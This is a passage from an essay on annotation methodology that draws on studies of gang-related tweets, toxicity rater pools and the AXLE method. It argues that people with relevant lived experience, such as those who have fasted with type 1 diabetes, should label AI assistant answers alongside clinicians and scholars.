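Standpoint theory, which comes from feminist philosophy, holds that people with less power may know some things better than people with more, because of what they go through and how they understand it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* names Sandra Harding among the scholars who wanted research to start from women's lived experience, particularly of caring work.

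Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, argues that whether a social position gives someone an advantage depends on the question and has to be investigated case by case. Wylie rejects two claims that critics often attribute to standpoint theory, that all women think alike and that oppressed people automatically know better, and doubts that any standpoint theorist ever held them. Wylie also denies that the most detached observer is always the best judge. Detachment helps with some questions, but feminist researchers with open political commitments have exposed assumptions that their fields had never examined.

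This version of the theory supports the second premise only for particular items. It gives a developer reason to find out whether people who have fasted with diabetes judge item C better than others do, but not to assume that they would judge every answer about Islam or diabetes better.

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) helps explain why developers may not already have this knowledge. Fricker describes two ways of wronging people as sources of knowledge. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives someone's word less credibility because of prejudice. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts for it. One of Fricker's examples is Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. The term "sexual harassment" was not yet in use, and when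 she applied for unemployment benefits, she struggled to explain why she had left. She wrote that it was for personal reasons, and her claim was refused.

Both have counterparts in labeling. If only a few annotators recognize an insult, software that gives less weight to annotators who differ from the majority can have the same effect as a prejudiced listener, even though the software isn't prejudiced. And if a form offers only "hateful" and "not hateful", annotators can't report a harm that its designers didn't think of. Adding a comment box is an easy partial remedy, as long as somebody reads the comments.

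### Bringing the idea into annotation

In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz and colleagues apply this idea to data labeling. They compare lived experience to a doctor's training, since both give an annotator knowledge of the problem. They add that relevant experience doesn't always follow demographic lines. Antiracist activists, for example, may recognize hate speech partly because of their activism.

Their guide asks dataset makers to record which perspectives they prioritized, how they found people with those perspectives, and whether the annotators include members of communities the resulting model could affect. It also recognizes that annotators may need to set their own experience aside in prescriptive labeling, such as applying a platform's policy.

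Díaz and colleagues work through an invented project that labels 20,000 Twitter posts for toxicity and selects annotators by asking whether they have direct experience of online harassment. This comes closer to the relevant knowledge than selecting by gender or race, but the project defines direct experience broadly enough to include people who have been harassed, people who have moderated forums, and anyone who has felt personally affected by harmful content. A forum moderator may know many kinds of abuse without knowing what it's like to receive it every day, so the screening question is too broad for items where that difference matters.

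In the invented project, annotators who have experienced harassment have to read more of it, which may bring back past trauma, so the project warns them in advance. Pharmacists checking doses don't usually face this risk.

Gautam, Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Experience-Centered AI*, extend the idea beyond annotation. Their framework calls for lived experience when developers define the problem, collect and label data, design the model, test it, and monitor it after release. This addition matters because annotators often can't repair a project that began with the wrong question. They want communities to lead the labeling, and they warn that annotators without relevant experience may mislabel items about health, cultural practices or marginalized identities.

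However, Gautam and colleagues don't test whether their framework improves models, and they leave large-scale validation to future work. One of their examples is AMIE, a medical AI system that did better than primary care physicians on 24 of 26 measures when actors playing patients rated the conversations. An actor can judge whether a doctor listened, but doesn't have to live with the illness or follow the treatment. Gautam and colleagues also count health practitioners' years of practice as lived experience. That is a reasonable use of the phrase, but it blurs the difference between a doctor and a patient, which matters when assigning items to annotators.

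### Objections to the argument

#### People in the same situation have different experiences

Dings and Strijbos (2025), in *Being in a position to know*, discuss how similar two people's experiences must be before one can understand the other. They cite a study of child and family services in which an expert by experience in addiction was asked to help mothers with substance abuse problems. Experience of addiction wasn't enough without experience of pregnancy and raising young children. In another case, young parents found an older expert's ideas about parenting old-fashioned and confusing. Sometimes a professional is better placed to understand a patient. For example, a clinician who shares a patient's ethnicity may understand how it affects the illness better than a former patient who doesn't.

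This is a good reason to choose several annotators who have the experience relevant to the item. Suppose one in five people who fast with diabetes can't follow a piece of advice because they work outdoors. One annotator chosen at random from people who fast with diabetes has a 20% chance of being in that position. The chance of including at least one such person rises to 67% with five annotators and 89% with ten.

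A majority vote would then usually discard that person's report. When the question is whether people can use advice, one credible report such as "I couldn't do this, because I work outdoors" deserves a follow-up even if four others had no trouble. Larkin and colleagues likewise treat differences between patients' accounts as information about the condition, not as a reason to doubt the patients.

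#### Experience may need reflection before it becomes knowledge

In the 1970s, Thomasina Borkman described expertise by experience as something people develop by reflecting on an experience, gaining knowledge from it, and then learning to use that knowledge to help others. Standpoint theorists similarly distinguish a social position, which everyone has, from a standpoint, which people achieve by working out how their position affects what they and others know. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò is more pessimistic, and calls pain "a poor teacher" in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*. For example, someone with diabetes who had one frightening night during Ramadan might wrongly conclude that nobody with the condition can ever fast.

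Dings and Strijbos reply that experience changes what people notice, even before they have drawn any lessons from it. In their invented example, Joanna, who has recovered from an eating disorder, sits in on a psychiatrist's conversation with Susan, who has one now. Joanna realizes that Susan keeps looking at the bookshelf to avoid the subject of her weight. She also knows that starting medication can change how a person sees themselves, and she suggests discussing it in those terms, which helps Susan express her worries. On this view, experience puts people in a good position to find things out, but they still need the skill to recognize where another person differs from them.

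How much reflection an annotator needs therefore depends on the question. Annotators need little to say how a sentence came across to them, but more to say how it would come across to other people in their situation, because they may assume that everyone reacts as they do. A developer can test this skill by asking annotators to predict other people's reactions and comparing the predictions with what people in that situation actually report. This is safer than having the developer's staff judge who has reflected enough, since staff might choose people who agree with them.

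#### Outsiders can learn by immersion

Harry Collins's own experience is evidence against the third premise. According to a review in American Scientist, he studied gravitational-wave physicists for a long time and learned to discuss their field well enough to pass for an expert, though he can't do their experiments or mathematics. If a sociologist can learn to talk like a physicist, a nurse who has spent ten years in a diabetes clinic can surely learn what patients mean by "going low" and why some of them avoid blood tests during Ramadan.

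Dings and Strijbos accept that clinicians can learn a lot by listening to patients and reading their accounts. But they think lived experience adds detail and practical significance that may be impossible to get any other way. This is plausible, but they don't test it. The argument holds without such a strong claim, because its third premise is only that outsiders can't easily get the same access.

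Whether it is cheaper to hire people with lived experience than to train outsiders depends on the number of items. Suppose an outsider paid $30 an hour needs 40 hours of reading and conversation to understand a situation well enough to label items about it. The training costs $1,200, which is 60 cents per item for 2,000 items but $24 per item for 50. A company building a diabetes app might sensibly pay for the training. A general assistant gets questions from people in thousands of situations, many of which supply only a few items each, so its developer would usually spend less by hiring people who already have the experience, if it can find them.

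People with relevant experience can also explain a common problem once in the written instructions, as a pharmacist could with weekly methotrexate. Annotators who lack that experience could then check, for example, whether an answer about Ramadan mentions that blood tests are allowed. But instructions cover only problems that someone has already described, and people who have fasted with diabetes would still be more likely to notice a new one.

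#### The people in the room may be the wrong people

Táíwò mainly criticizes the practice of deferring to whichever member of a marginalized group happens to be present. He describes a journalist, Helen, who offered to hand him a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was a professor who hadn't grown up in the kind of poor, segregated neighborhood she had in mind. He thinks that if he had, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone together. The advantages that bring people into influential discussions also make them less typical of the people they are supposed to speak for. Táíwò warns that deferring to them can lead to "elite capture", in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources.

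The same thing can easily happen on a labeling platform, where workers need an internet connection, spare time and often good English. The annotator a developer finds for item C may have a desk job and a sensor that sends blood sugar readings to a phone, and may have little idea how the advice would work for a construction worker who has to buy test strips one box at a time.

This is a serious objection to how developers are likely to recruit, but it does not refute the premises, since the construction worker does have the relevant experience. Developers can ask about specific circumstances and recruit through clinics or community groups as well as online. They should also verify annotators' answers where possible.

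Táíwò still wants people to listen to those affected, but he prefers to build institutions in which they can work with others toward a practical goal. His example is Flint, Michigan. The city changed its water source in April 2014, and within a month residents were reporting that their tap water was discolored and smelled alarming. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. Residents could tell that something was wrong, but they couldn't see or smell dissolved lead. They distributed sample kits to their neighbors and worked with outside scientists whose laboratories could test for it.

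### When a patient and a physician disagree

Suppose an assistant advises a woman with rheumatoid arthritis to take her 15 mg of methotrexate every Monday morning, and adds that any nausea is usually mild. A rheumatologist approves the answer, but another annotator, who has taken methotrexate for six years, rates it poor. She feels sick and exhausted the day after each dose, so she takes hers on Friday evenings. She says people with weekday jobs who follow this advice will miss work or quietly skip doses.

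| Question | Who has the better evidence |
|---|---|
| Is 15 mg once a week a suitable dose? | The physician |
| Is it medically safe to choose Friday instead of Monday? | The physician |
| What is the day after a dose like? | The patient, for her own case |
| Did the methotrexate cause her nausea? | The physician, using the patient's record of when it started |
| How many patients feel this sick? | Neither (this needs a trial or a survey) |
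| What could make someone with a weekday job skip doses? | The patient |

Larkin and colleagues quote a popular joke in which a doctor tells a patient not to confuse a Google search with six years of medical school, and the patient replies that the doctor shouldn't confuse a one-hour lecture on the condition with 20 years of living with it. Both have a point, but neither kind of experience answers every question. The doctor has seen hundreds of patients, though perhaps few who admitted to skipping doses, while the patient knows one case in great detail.

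In this example, the two annotators' judgments are compatible because the physician judged whether the advice was medically correct and the patient judged whether people could live with it. If the developer had asked only "Is this a good answer?", the labels would have looked like a disagreement. Separate questions would show that the dose is right and that the answer should let the user choose a convenient day. After a doctor has explained the alternatives, the woman taking the drug should decide whether relief from arthritis is worth a day of nausea every week.

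Sometimes a patient and a physician disagree about the same fact. Suppose the patient says that it's safe to take a double dose after missing a week, because she has done so twice without harm. The physician has much better evidence here. Even if a double dose seriously harmed one person in a hundred, someone who took two would have a 98% chance of avoiding serious harm. But if the physician believes that patients don't skip doses, since they always report taking them, the patient may know better, especially if she has told her own doctor that she took doses she had skipped.

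## Language and advice specific to a community

If people who have been in a situation know things that outsiders don't, the two groups should label some items differently and others similarly. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) looked for such differences in the Twitter posts of young people with ties to gangs in Chicago, whose language outsiders easily misread.

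### Four annotators and 1,851 tweets

The tweets, all with images, came from 173 users in the network of Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old who described herself as a gang member and died in 2014. The researchers wanted to train software to recognize aggression, loss (such as mourning a friend) and substance use.

Two of the annotators were insiders who knew the community from living or working in it. A local violence prevention organization picked them for their knowledge of the area's language and gangs. Both were African American and in their twenties, and one did outreach work for the organization. The other two were master's students in social work, one African American and one white, with professional experience in areas such as criminal justice and community work. The students prepared more thoroughly than most outsiders who label data. They learned about the area's gang rivalries, spent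 a week observing 20 of the users online, and practiced on 100 posts with feedback.

| Share of tweets with each label | Student 1 | Student 2 | Insider 1 | Insider 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 2.9% | 4.8% | 13.4% | 20.3% |
| Loss | 15.9% | 15.3% | 18.6% | 11.8% |
| Substance use | 11.7% | 17.2% | 12.6% | 12.3% |

The students and insiders saw loss and substance use in largely the same tweets, but agreed much less about aggression. The correlation between the two groups' combined labels was 0.84 for loss, 0.78 for substance use and 0.38 for aggression. The published percentages imply that the two insiders agreed that about 190 tweets were aggressive, while the two students agreed on fewer than 20.

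Hand gestures account for much of the gap. They appeared in 572 of the images, and the groups disagreed about aggression on about 42% of those, compared with 19% of all tweets. In about 95% of all their disagreements about aggression, only the insiders saw it. They explained in interviews that "throwing up" a gang's sign shows affiliation with the gang, while "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect for it. The students were no more likely to mark a tweet as aggressive when it showed a gesture. Hiring more students wouldn't have helped, since they too would have lacked the insiders' knowledge.

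One insider also recognized a handmade card as the kind people send from prison, and labeled the tweet as loss. Both insiders knew that a drawing of several faces showed local rappers who had died violently.

The pattern reversed for the 185 images that showed a joint. The groups disagreed about substance use on about 25% of these, nearly always because the students had marked it and the insiders hadn't. Perhaps the insiders found a joint too ordinary to define what a post was about. But when the two students disagreed with each other over such an image, the second student was almost always the one who had marked substance use, so the reversal may be due in large part to one person's habits.

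### Knowledge or a different threshold?

The interviews about hand gestures suggest that the students missed aggression in some tweets, but the groups also differed in what they counted as aggression. Patton and colleagues gave the insiders no definition of aggression because they wanted to learn from them what the word should cover.

The two groups may also have feared different mistakes. Patton and colleagues suggest that an insider who overlooks a threat could put an acquaintance's life at risk, while the students may have worried about stereotyping young Black people. Either worry could be the right one, depending on how people use the software. A false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary conversation if an outreach worker uses the software to decide whom to check on, but it could contribute to an arrest if the police use it. The paper cites a case in New York City in which police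 misread gestures that young Black men had made on Facebook and arrested more than 100 of them, including some who had nothing to do with the crime.

With only two people per group, individual differences matter a lot. The insiders disagreed with each other about aggression on about 29% of the images with hand gestures. There was also no independent record of what the people who posted the tweets had meant. The insiders admitted to sometimes selecting the wrong label by accident. On average, they finished the set within 48 hours of receiving it. Even if they worked for 20 of those hours, they would have had only about 39 seconds per tweet.

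A better test would give everyone the same definition and ask what the gesture in each image means and whether the post is aggressive. If the students got the meaning wrong, that would show a lack of knowledge. If both groups agreed on the meaning but still labeled the post differently, they would be applying different thresholds for aggression.

Patton and colleagues trained a simple model to predict which tweets the two groups would label differently, using nine things visible in the images, such as handguns and hand gestures. After 50 tweets it reached an F1 score of about 0.55, compared with a baseline of about 0.25. A system that routes images to annotators therefore doesn't have to interpret a gesture to send the image to someone who can. But people had tagged those nine things by hand in every image, and the handmade prison card wasn't one of them.

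### Larger pools of raters

Later work used more annotators and broader groups. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal and colleagues compared pools of raters who identified as African American, as LGBTQ, or as neither. Raters' identity significantly affected how toxic they found comments about identity. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes a similar finding that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group.

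Such results show that a developer can change a toxicity dataset by changing who labels it, but not which labels are better. People who flag more comments about their own group may recognize insults that others miss, or they may recognize the same insults and mind them more. Which explanation is right doesn't matter if the label is meant to record how the group sees a comment, but it does if the label is meant to record a fact, such as what a coded phrase means.

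### Are insiders more accurate?

*The Consensus Trap* makes a stronger claim, citing Wallace and colleagues as showing that people with direct lived experience are significantly more accurate than paid crowdworkers on tasks that need specialized knowledge. The cited study did not make that comparison, which is the one a developer needs.

In *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions*, Wallace, Massachi and colleagues (2025) studied a public spreadsheet of computer science professors, with details such as their universities, degrees and research areas. They compared edits by unpaid visitors with edits by crowdworkers they hired. The visitors were about 1.9 times as accurate on hard-to-find information and 1.5 times as accurate on information that required knowledge of the field.

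Knowledge may explain part of this. Among those who took an optional survey, the visitors rated their knowledge of computer science at 3.8 out of 5 on average, and the crowdworkers rated theirs between 2.4 and 2.9, depending on their pay. But the visitors also chose to be there and could edit whatever they liked, while each crowdworker had to add a missing professor at an assigned university. The study is good evidence that interested volunteers can do better than paid strangers, and the review cites it for that finding elsewhere.

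Rubya, Numainville and Yarosh (2020), in *Comparing Generic and Community-Situated Crowdsourcing for Data Validation*, come closer to testing lived experience. The task was to check data related to recovery from substance use disorders, and they reasoned that knowing a recovery community's background and norms could make people more accurate. They compared recruiting ordinary crowdworkers, recruiting community members on a general crowdwork platform, and recruiting community members from online recovery communities.

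Insiders recruited through these two routes may not be equally good annotators. Some people on a platform may know the community only slightly or falsely claim to belong to it. People recruited from an online recovery community are more likely to know it well, but they may also care more about getting the data right. If their labels were more accurate, a developer couldn't tell from accuracy alone how much of the difference came from knowledge and how much from motivation.

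### Judging AI advice

None of these studies had insiders judge an assistant's advice, and annotation research has focused much more on hateful language than on advice. Of the 346 papers in *The Consensus Trap*, 99 were mainly about subjective judgments such as toxicity, hate speech and safety, and 29 were mainly about AI alignment or RLHF. Only some of those 29 would involve advice.

Advice deserves more attention because it can harm people without containing an offensive word. *DisaBench* (2026) is a set of 525 prompts and model responses for studying harms to disabled people. Its categories of harm come from work with experts on disability and on red teaming, which means trying to provoke bad behavior from a system. The responses were rarely overtly toxic, but their harms included bad advice, pity and lower-quality service, which toxicity classifiers don't flag.

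*DisaBench* follows the social model of disability, which holds that badly designed surroundings, not diagnoses, disable people. This view affects what counts as good advice. Suppose a wheelchair user asks how to get to a job interview in a building with steps at the entrance. One answer is to bring a strong friend, and another is to ask the employer about a step-free entrance or a different room. Both sound polite and helpful, but a wheelchair user may see the first as undignified, dangerous and likely to spoil the interview.

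*DisaBench* argues for using annotators with relevant lived experience because people disagree about where harm begins. Researchers could measure how much these annotators add by giving the same responses and categories to people without disabilities. People without disabilities might easily spot pity when given the category, but still approve of advice that doesn't work.

In the lupus experiment mentioned earlier, patients and rheumatologists differed over which answers were empathetic. Those ratings show how advice comes across, but not whether anybody could follow it. According to *The Consensus Trap*, academic and clinical experts often overestimate how well people with intellectual disabilities understand simplified texts. Researchers can test understanding without relying on either group's opinion by giving people the text and then asking them what it said.

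The same approach could test advice. Suppose an assistant tells someone with a controlling partner to save a helpline's number on their phone. A survivor of abuse might object that the partner checks the phone. A developer could ask survivors and other annotators to predict which advice would be unsafe or impossible to follow, then compare their predictions with what support workers have seen while helping many people in that position. For item C, people with diabetes who fast could report afterward which instructions they managed to follow. Unlike a simple comparison of labels, either test could show when insiders are wrong.

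Some researchers use language models in place of insiders. In *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), models scored comments from 0 to 10 for toxicity and ableism (prejudice against disabled people), and the prompts included the role of "a person with a disability in India". Such role-play is inexpensive, but a model has no new experience to report, and *The Consensus Trap* cites work in which models consistently underestimated subtle ableism that disabled people flagged.

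### Why demographic proxies predict labels poorly

Developers who want community insiders often recruit by gender, religion or ethnicity because platforms already record these categories. A category used this way is a demographic proxy for experience that nobody has checked.

Groups can differ clearly on average even when group membership is a poor predictor of any one person's labels, so the findings about rater pools don't necessarily justify the practice. Suppose 60% of LGBTQ annotators and 40% of other annotators would call a certain reply hateful. If the groups are the same size, guessing each annotator's label from their group will be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random. The 20-point difference between the groups explains only 4% of the variation in labels, and the rest is variation within the groups.

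*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) cites research in which models predicted an annotator's labels much better from that person's own earlier labels than from demographic information. The cited research also found that telling a language model to answer as a person with certain demographic traits reproduced only a small part of the variation among real annotators.

One reason is that the categories are coarse. Most Muslims, for example, have never fasted with diabetes. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed emphasize another reason, which is that annotators may have relevant experience and not use it. Someone clicking through hundreds of posts may apply the definition on the screen without thinking about their own life.

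Asking directly about the experience solves the first problem, but when the experience is rare, most of the people who pass the screening can be unsuitable. Suppose a platform has 10,000 annotators, of whom 500 are Muslim. If one in 200 of the Muslim annotators has type 1 diabetes, and half of those have fasted with it, the platform has one or two suitable annotators for item C. If just 2% of the other Muslim annotators tick the box by mistake or because they want the work, ten unsuitable people will also pass, and only about one in nine of those who pass will have the experience.

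### A conversation before labeling

*Activating the Annotator* tests AXLE, a method for getting annotators to use their own experience. Each annotator reads a short story about a public dispute, such as a town meeting over housing for migrants. A language model then asks up to five questions about how the dispute relates to the annotator's life. It turns the answers into a first-person account, averaging 174 words, which the annotator can reread while labeling.

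The experiment had 104 annotators and 30 invented social media posts, ten each about immigration, religion, and gender or sexuality. The posts contained no slurs and could pass for ordinary opinions, but the researchers wrote them so that people from the targeted group would plausibly read them differently. Each annotator rated how harmful the ten posts on one subject were, from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful), and how relevant their identity or experience felt to each post. Sixty had the conversation first and 44 didn't. Half of the annotators had passed a screening for relevant experience.

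| | Screened for experience | Not screened for it | With conversation | Without conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt relevance (1–5) | 3.38 | 2.97 | 3.35 | 2.94 |
| Harm rating (1–5) | no significant difference | no significant difference | 3.12 | 2.78 |

People who had passed the screening found the posts more relevant to themselves but didn't rate them significantly more or less harmful. The conversation raised ratings of both relevance and harm, and the share of "clearly harmful" labels rose from 9.5% to 17.3%.

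Agreement fell from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.111 without the conversation to 0.066 with it, both close to chance. The values are low partly because the researchers chose posts that people with different backgrounds would read differently. Munir and colleagues see the fall as a success because they wanted annotators to bring different experiences to the posts, but it would be a failure in a project where everyone was supposed to apply the same policy.

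The annotators' written reasons changed too. In a sample of 240, the share that cited the annotator's own experience, group or familiarity with this kind of talk rose from 20.8% to 50.8%, while the share that relied only on the literal wording fell from 40.8% to 12.5%.

#### How much weight the result can bear

Screening for lived experience did not change the harm ratings, but the screening was crude, and a more specific one might have shown a difference. For the posts about gender and sexuality, any woman qualified as having relevant experience, even if the post was about gay or transgender people. For religion, five of the 12 people classed as lacking experience later said that they had it.

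Harm ratings could also have risen because the annotators guessed what the researchers wanted. People who have just spent several minutes discussing their background with a chatbot may infer that they should take the posts seriously. Munir and colleagues reply that this would have made the annotators agree more, but it could instead lower agreement, because some people respond to such a hint and others ignore it. This explanation fits the posts about gender less well, since their average harm rating barely moved (from 2.94 to 2.88) while the labels became more spread out. That result comes from only a few posts and 24 annotators.

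More than half of the annotators worked on the immigration posts, when the researchers were still adjusting the method. The researchers also ran many comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck. They call the study preliminary and describe its effects as an upper bound for ordinary posts.

The conversation had its largest effect on annotators who hadn't passed the screening. Some of them judged posts about gender by drawing on their social class or the region where they grew up. Lived experience of that kind may not help them recognize a coded insult to transgender people. The conversation also didn't make annotators more tentative. In about 71% of the sampled reasons, they committed to a single reading, compared with 64% without the conversation. A developer who used AXLE instead of recruiting insiders could end up with outsiders who are just as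 confident but now reason from the wrong experience.

Adding it to recruitment would cost about two Canadian dollars per person in pay, since the median session took 7.6 minutes longer and the study paid 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried a related method with 30 crowdworkers, who reflected on how their social position affected their judgments as they labeled. A developer can learn more from their notes than from a box ticked at sign-up, although the study was not designed to show whether the labels improved.

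### Finding insiders

Patton and colleagues avoided the problem of false claims on a platform by asking a local organization to choose people it already knew. A researcher then confirmed that these people knew the community. For item C, a diabetes clinic or a mosque could pass an invitation to many more suitable people than a general platform is likely to have.

Organizations have their own outlooks and limited contacts, though. The Chicago group worked to prevent violence, and someone who does that work may be especially alert to signs of it. A clinic will mostly know patients who keep their appointments, and a mosque may know few people who have stopped attending because they can't fast. A developer should recruit through several routes and ask candidates to describe the relevant experience in their own words. A question such as "What do you do if your blood sugar drops an hour before sunset?"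 reveals more than a checkbox. A short call is better than a form for these questions, since anyone can now get a plausible answer from a chatbot.

Insiders can also help before labeling starts. Munir and colleagues cite a project in which people who stutter helped design the guidelines for labeling stuttered speech. They also cite one in which transgender and nonbinary people labeled a dataset for detecting transphobia.

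*The Consensus Trap* reports that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, which excludes them from most annotation tools because those need a computer. Of the studies it reviewed, 72.8% focused on wealthy or Western countries and 10.1% on poorer ones. It also describes workers who suppress their own cultural judgments and guess what the client wants because they fear losing their pay. A developer who recruits people for their different perspectives therefore has to promise not to reject work for being different, and has to check for carelessness without treating different answers as errors.

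### Pay

Insiders may still need to be paid to annotate an assistant's outputs, even though unpaid visitors did better than paid crowdworkers on the spreadsheet of professors. People who correct a public spreadsheet help everyone who uses it, whereas people who annotate for a company that sells an assistant are improving its product. Unpaid work also favors people with time to spare, so the construction worker who fasts with diabetes is less likely to take part.

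Higher pay gives people more reason to claim an experience they haven't had. In Wallace and colleagues' survey, crowdworkers paid $8 an hour reported more knowledge of computer science than those paid $12 or $16, although the groups were small. The remedy is to check people's experience before they start, without advertising which answers will qualify them, and then pay them properly.

How much these annotators should earn is debatable. AXLE paid its annotators ordinary crowdwork rates, including those recruited for their experience. On the platforms described earlier, even the lowest median pay for medical and nursing specialists was $37 an hour. If a developer hires someone for knowledge that few others have, it is hard to see why only people with a license should earn more. Many insiders went through a good deal to gain their knowledge, which weakens the argument sometimes made that professionals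 should earn more because they paid for their training.

### Distress

Insiders often have to read about the worst things that have happened to them. During AXLE's conversations, several participants described discrimination, religious hostility or insecure immigration status. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that their method deliberately creates this emotional burden, and that anyone who uses it widely should account for its effect on the workers. They limited the conversation to five turns and had the model end it gently. They also say that the model didn't press people who gave little detail on sensitive subjects.

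That last safeguard is hard to guarantee. When an answer had fewer than 12 words, the model's general rule was to stay on the subject and ask for a specific memory. A short answer may mean that someone is bored or that the subject is painful, and a language model may not be able to distinguish the two. A visible "skip this" button would be safer than relying on the model.

Labeling posts from one's own community brings other risks. The Chicago insiders recognized people in the photographs, some of whom were dead. Annotators may come across a friend without warning, and their neighbors may resent them for labeling local people's posts as aggressive. Developers should let annotators skip any item without losing pay and keep their names out of the released data. They should also tell annotators who will use the labels before they agree to the work, because someone who would gladly help an outreach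 program might refuse to help the police with the same images.

### The burden on small groups

A small community can also get too many requests. Suppose developers can reach 400 people who have fasted with type 1 diabetes. If 50 companies each want 20 of them for ten hours, they need 10,000 hours in total, or 25 hours per person. Most will decline, so the work will fall on the same few people, whose views will shape every company's assistant.

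Companies could reduce the load by sharing labels, or by paying a patient organization to maintain one set of test questions that they all use. They could also use insiders only for the items that need them, which Patton and colleagues' disagreement predictor might help identify. In Chicago, the students' training also included the insiders' explanations, so that they could handle more posts themselves.

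Shared labels go out of date. Slang changes quickly, and a gesture that was an insult in 2017 may mean something else now. Diabetes advice changes more slowly, but new sensors and insulin pumps change what a person can safely do during a fast. Whoever maintains the labels would need to pay a few insiders to recheck a sample every year or so, then replace the items whose meaning has changed.

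## Items that need several kinds of annotator

No single kind of annotator can judge the whole answer in item C. People with type 1 diabetes who have fasted can say whether the advice is possible to follow, but most of them can't say whether a new insulin schedule is safe. A diabetes specialist can judge the schedule's safety but may not know what Islam requires of someone who has to break a fast early.

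Coyne mainly recommends that developers split an item into separate questions, each with its own annotators, instructions, checks and aggregation rule, instead of asking for one overall judgment. Coyne divides even "helpful" into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and cites research in which labels for separate aspects of an answer worked better than overall labels. Running many labeling processes takes more computing power than running one, and Coyne accepts that at some point another question isn't worth adding.

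### Item C, question by question

Suppose the assistant tells the user to skip long-acting insulin on fasting days because they won't be eating. It recommends testing blood sugar before dawn, at noon, mid-afternoon and at sunset, and says to end the fast and take sugar if a reading falls below 70 mg/dL. It adds that the user should make up any broken day after Ramadan, and that the decision to fast is theirs.

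The insulin advice goes to a clinician who treats type 1 diabetes. The clinician would fail the answer just for advising someone to skip insulin on a day without food. People with type 1 diabetes need some background insulin even when they eat nothing, and going without it can cause ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. A crowdworker might well approve the advice because it sounds sensible.

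The sentence about making up broken days goes to people who know the practice well, such as an imam or a scholar of Islamic law. They would probably call it incomplete. Someone with a temporary illness makes up the missed days later, but many scholars say that a person whose illness makes fasting permanently unsafe should instead feed a poor person for each day. Schools of law differ on some details, so one scholar may not be enough.

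People with diabetes who have fasted judge whether the plan is usable. Four tests a day may be easy for an office worker but not for a bus driver, who can't stop the bus at noon. The developer should ask several people whether the plan would break down and where.

The assistant could refuse to give a plan until the user has seen a doctor, give a plan with a warning, or give the plan without commenting on the user's decision. None of the annotators above has special authority on how far the assistant should defer to the user, so the designers or a representative sample of the public should choose. They need to choose only once, because crowdworkers can then check each answer against the written policy.

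| Question about item C | Who answers | What to do when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Is the insulin advice safe? | Clinicians who treat type 1 diabetes | Look for a mistake, a missing fact or unsettled evidence |
| Does it describe the religious exemptions correctly? | People versed in the practice | Check whether they follow different schools |
| Could someone follow it? | People with type 1 diabetes who have fasted | Keep each obstacle they report |
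| How far should the assistant defer to the user? | The designers or a representative sample, once | Settle it by the designers' decision or a vote |

Asking the clinician first can reduce the cost. If the clinician charges $30 per answer and rejects 40% of answers, and the other annotators together cost $60 per answer, not sending them the rejected answers saves an average of $24 per answer. However, nobody then learns whether the rejected answers were usable.

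### Putting the labels back together

Training usually needs one signal per answer, so the developer has to combine the separate labels. The developer could train a reward model for each question and add up the scores, or could discard every answer that fails on safety and rank the rest by the other questions.

Suppose two corrected answers describe the exemptions equally well. The cautious one includes seven blood tests a day and scores 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for usability. The simple one includes three tests and scores 0.6 and 0.9. If safety and usability count equally, the simple answer scores higher, 1.5 to 1.3. If safety counts twice as much, the cautious answer scores higher, 2.2 to 2.1. The ranking changes when safety counts about 1.67 times as much as usability (0.5/0.3), but none of the annotators supplied a weight.

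A safety cutoff has the same problem. A cutoff of 0.7 removes the simple answer, while a cutoff of 0.5 keeps it, and it then wins on usability. A very high cutoff might remove every answer except a refusal to help, which contains no unsafe insulin advice but leaves a person who fasts anyway without a plan.

A combined score can also give one group more weight without anyone choosing this. If clinicians prefer one answer 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score gap of about 2.2. If people who have fasted prefer the other answer 70% of the time, the gap is about 0.85. Adding the two groups' scores equally therefore gives the clinicians about 2.6 times the influence, because they agreed with each other more. Similarly, averaging three questions about safety with one about usability gives safety more weight.

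#### Who sets the weights?

The main objection to splitting items is that an engineer decides how much each answer matters after experts and insiders have answered their separate questions. Coyne replies that every method has weights, and that an annotator who gives a single overall preference does the weighing mentally, where nobody can inspect it. Coyne adds that a developer can apply the same scheme to the choice of weights, by asking whether it belongs to the designers, to people with evidence, or to the public.

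The first reply is right, and it is a good reason to prefer explicit weights to hidden ones. The second needs more detail, because hardly anyone can say whether safety should count 1.5 times or twice as much as usability.

Part of the conflict may be factual. For example, the cautious plan might carry a 1% risk of a dangerous low during the month for people who follow it, and the simple plan 3%, while people who abandon either plan face 10%. If 40% follow the cautious plan and 90% follow the simple one, the overall risks are 6.4% and 3.7%, so the simple plan is safer in practice and no one has to trade safety against usability. Clinicians can estimate the risks, and people who have fasted can help predict who will give up.

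Somebody must still decide how much risk is acceptable for the sake of fasting. A developer could show people complete answers along with the specialists' findings, ask which they prefer, and estimate the weights from their choices. Those weights would reflect the values of whoever made the choices, and the general public might care less about fasting than observant Muslims do. Alternatively, the assistant could offer both plans, explain the difference and let the user choose. The person who bears the risk would then decide how to weigh it against fasting, although somebody would still have to decide that the user should have the choice.

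Combined labels for the parts of an answer can also differ from people's judgment of the whole, as in the experiment with pet policies described earlier. After combining the labels for item C, a developer should have a few people judge complete answers, to see whether anyone would want the ones that scored highest.

### Med-PaLM's two groups of raters

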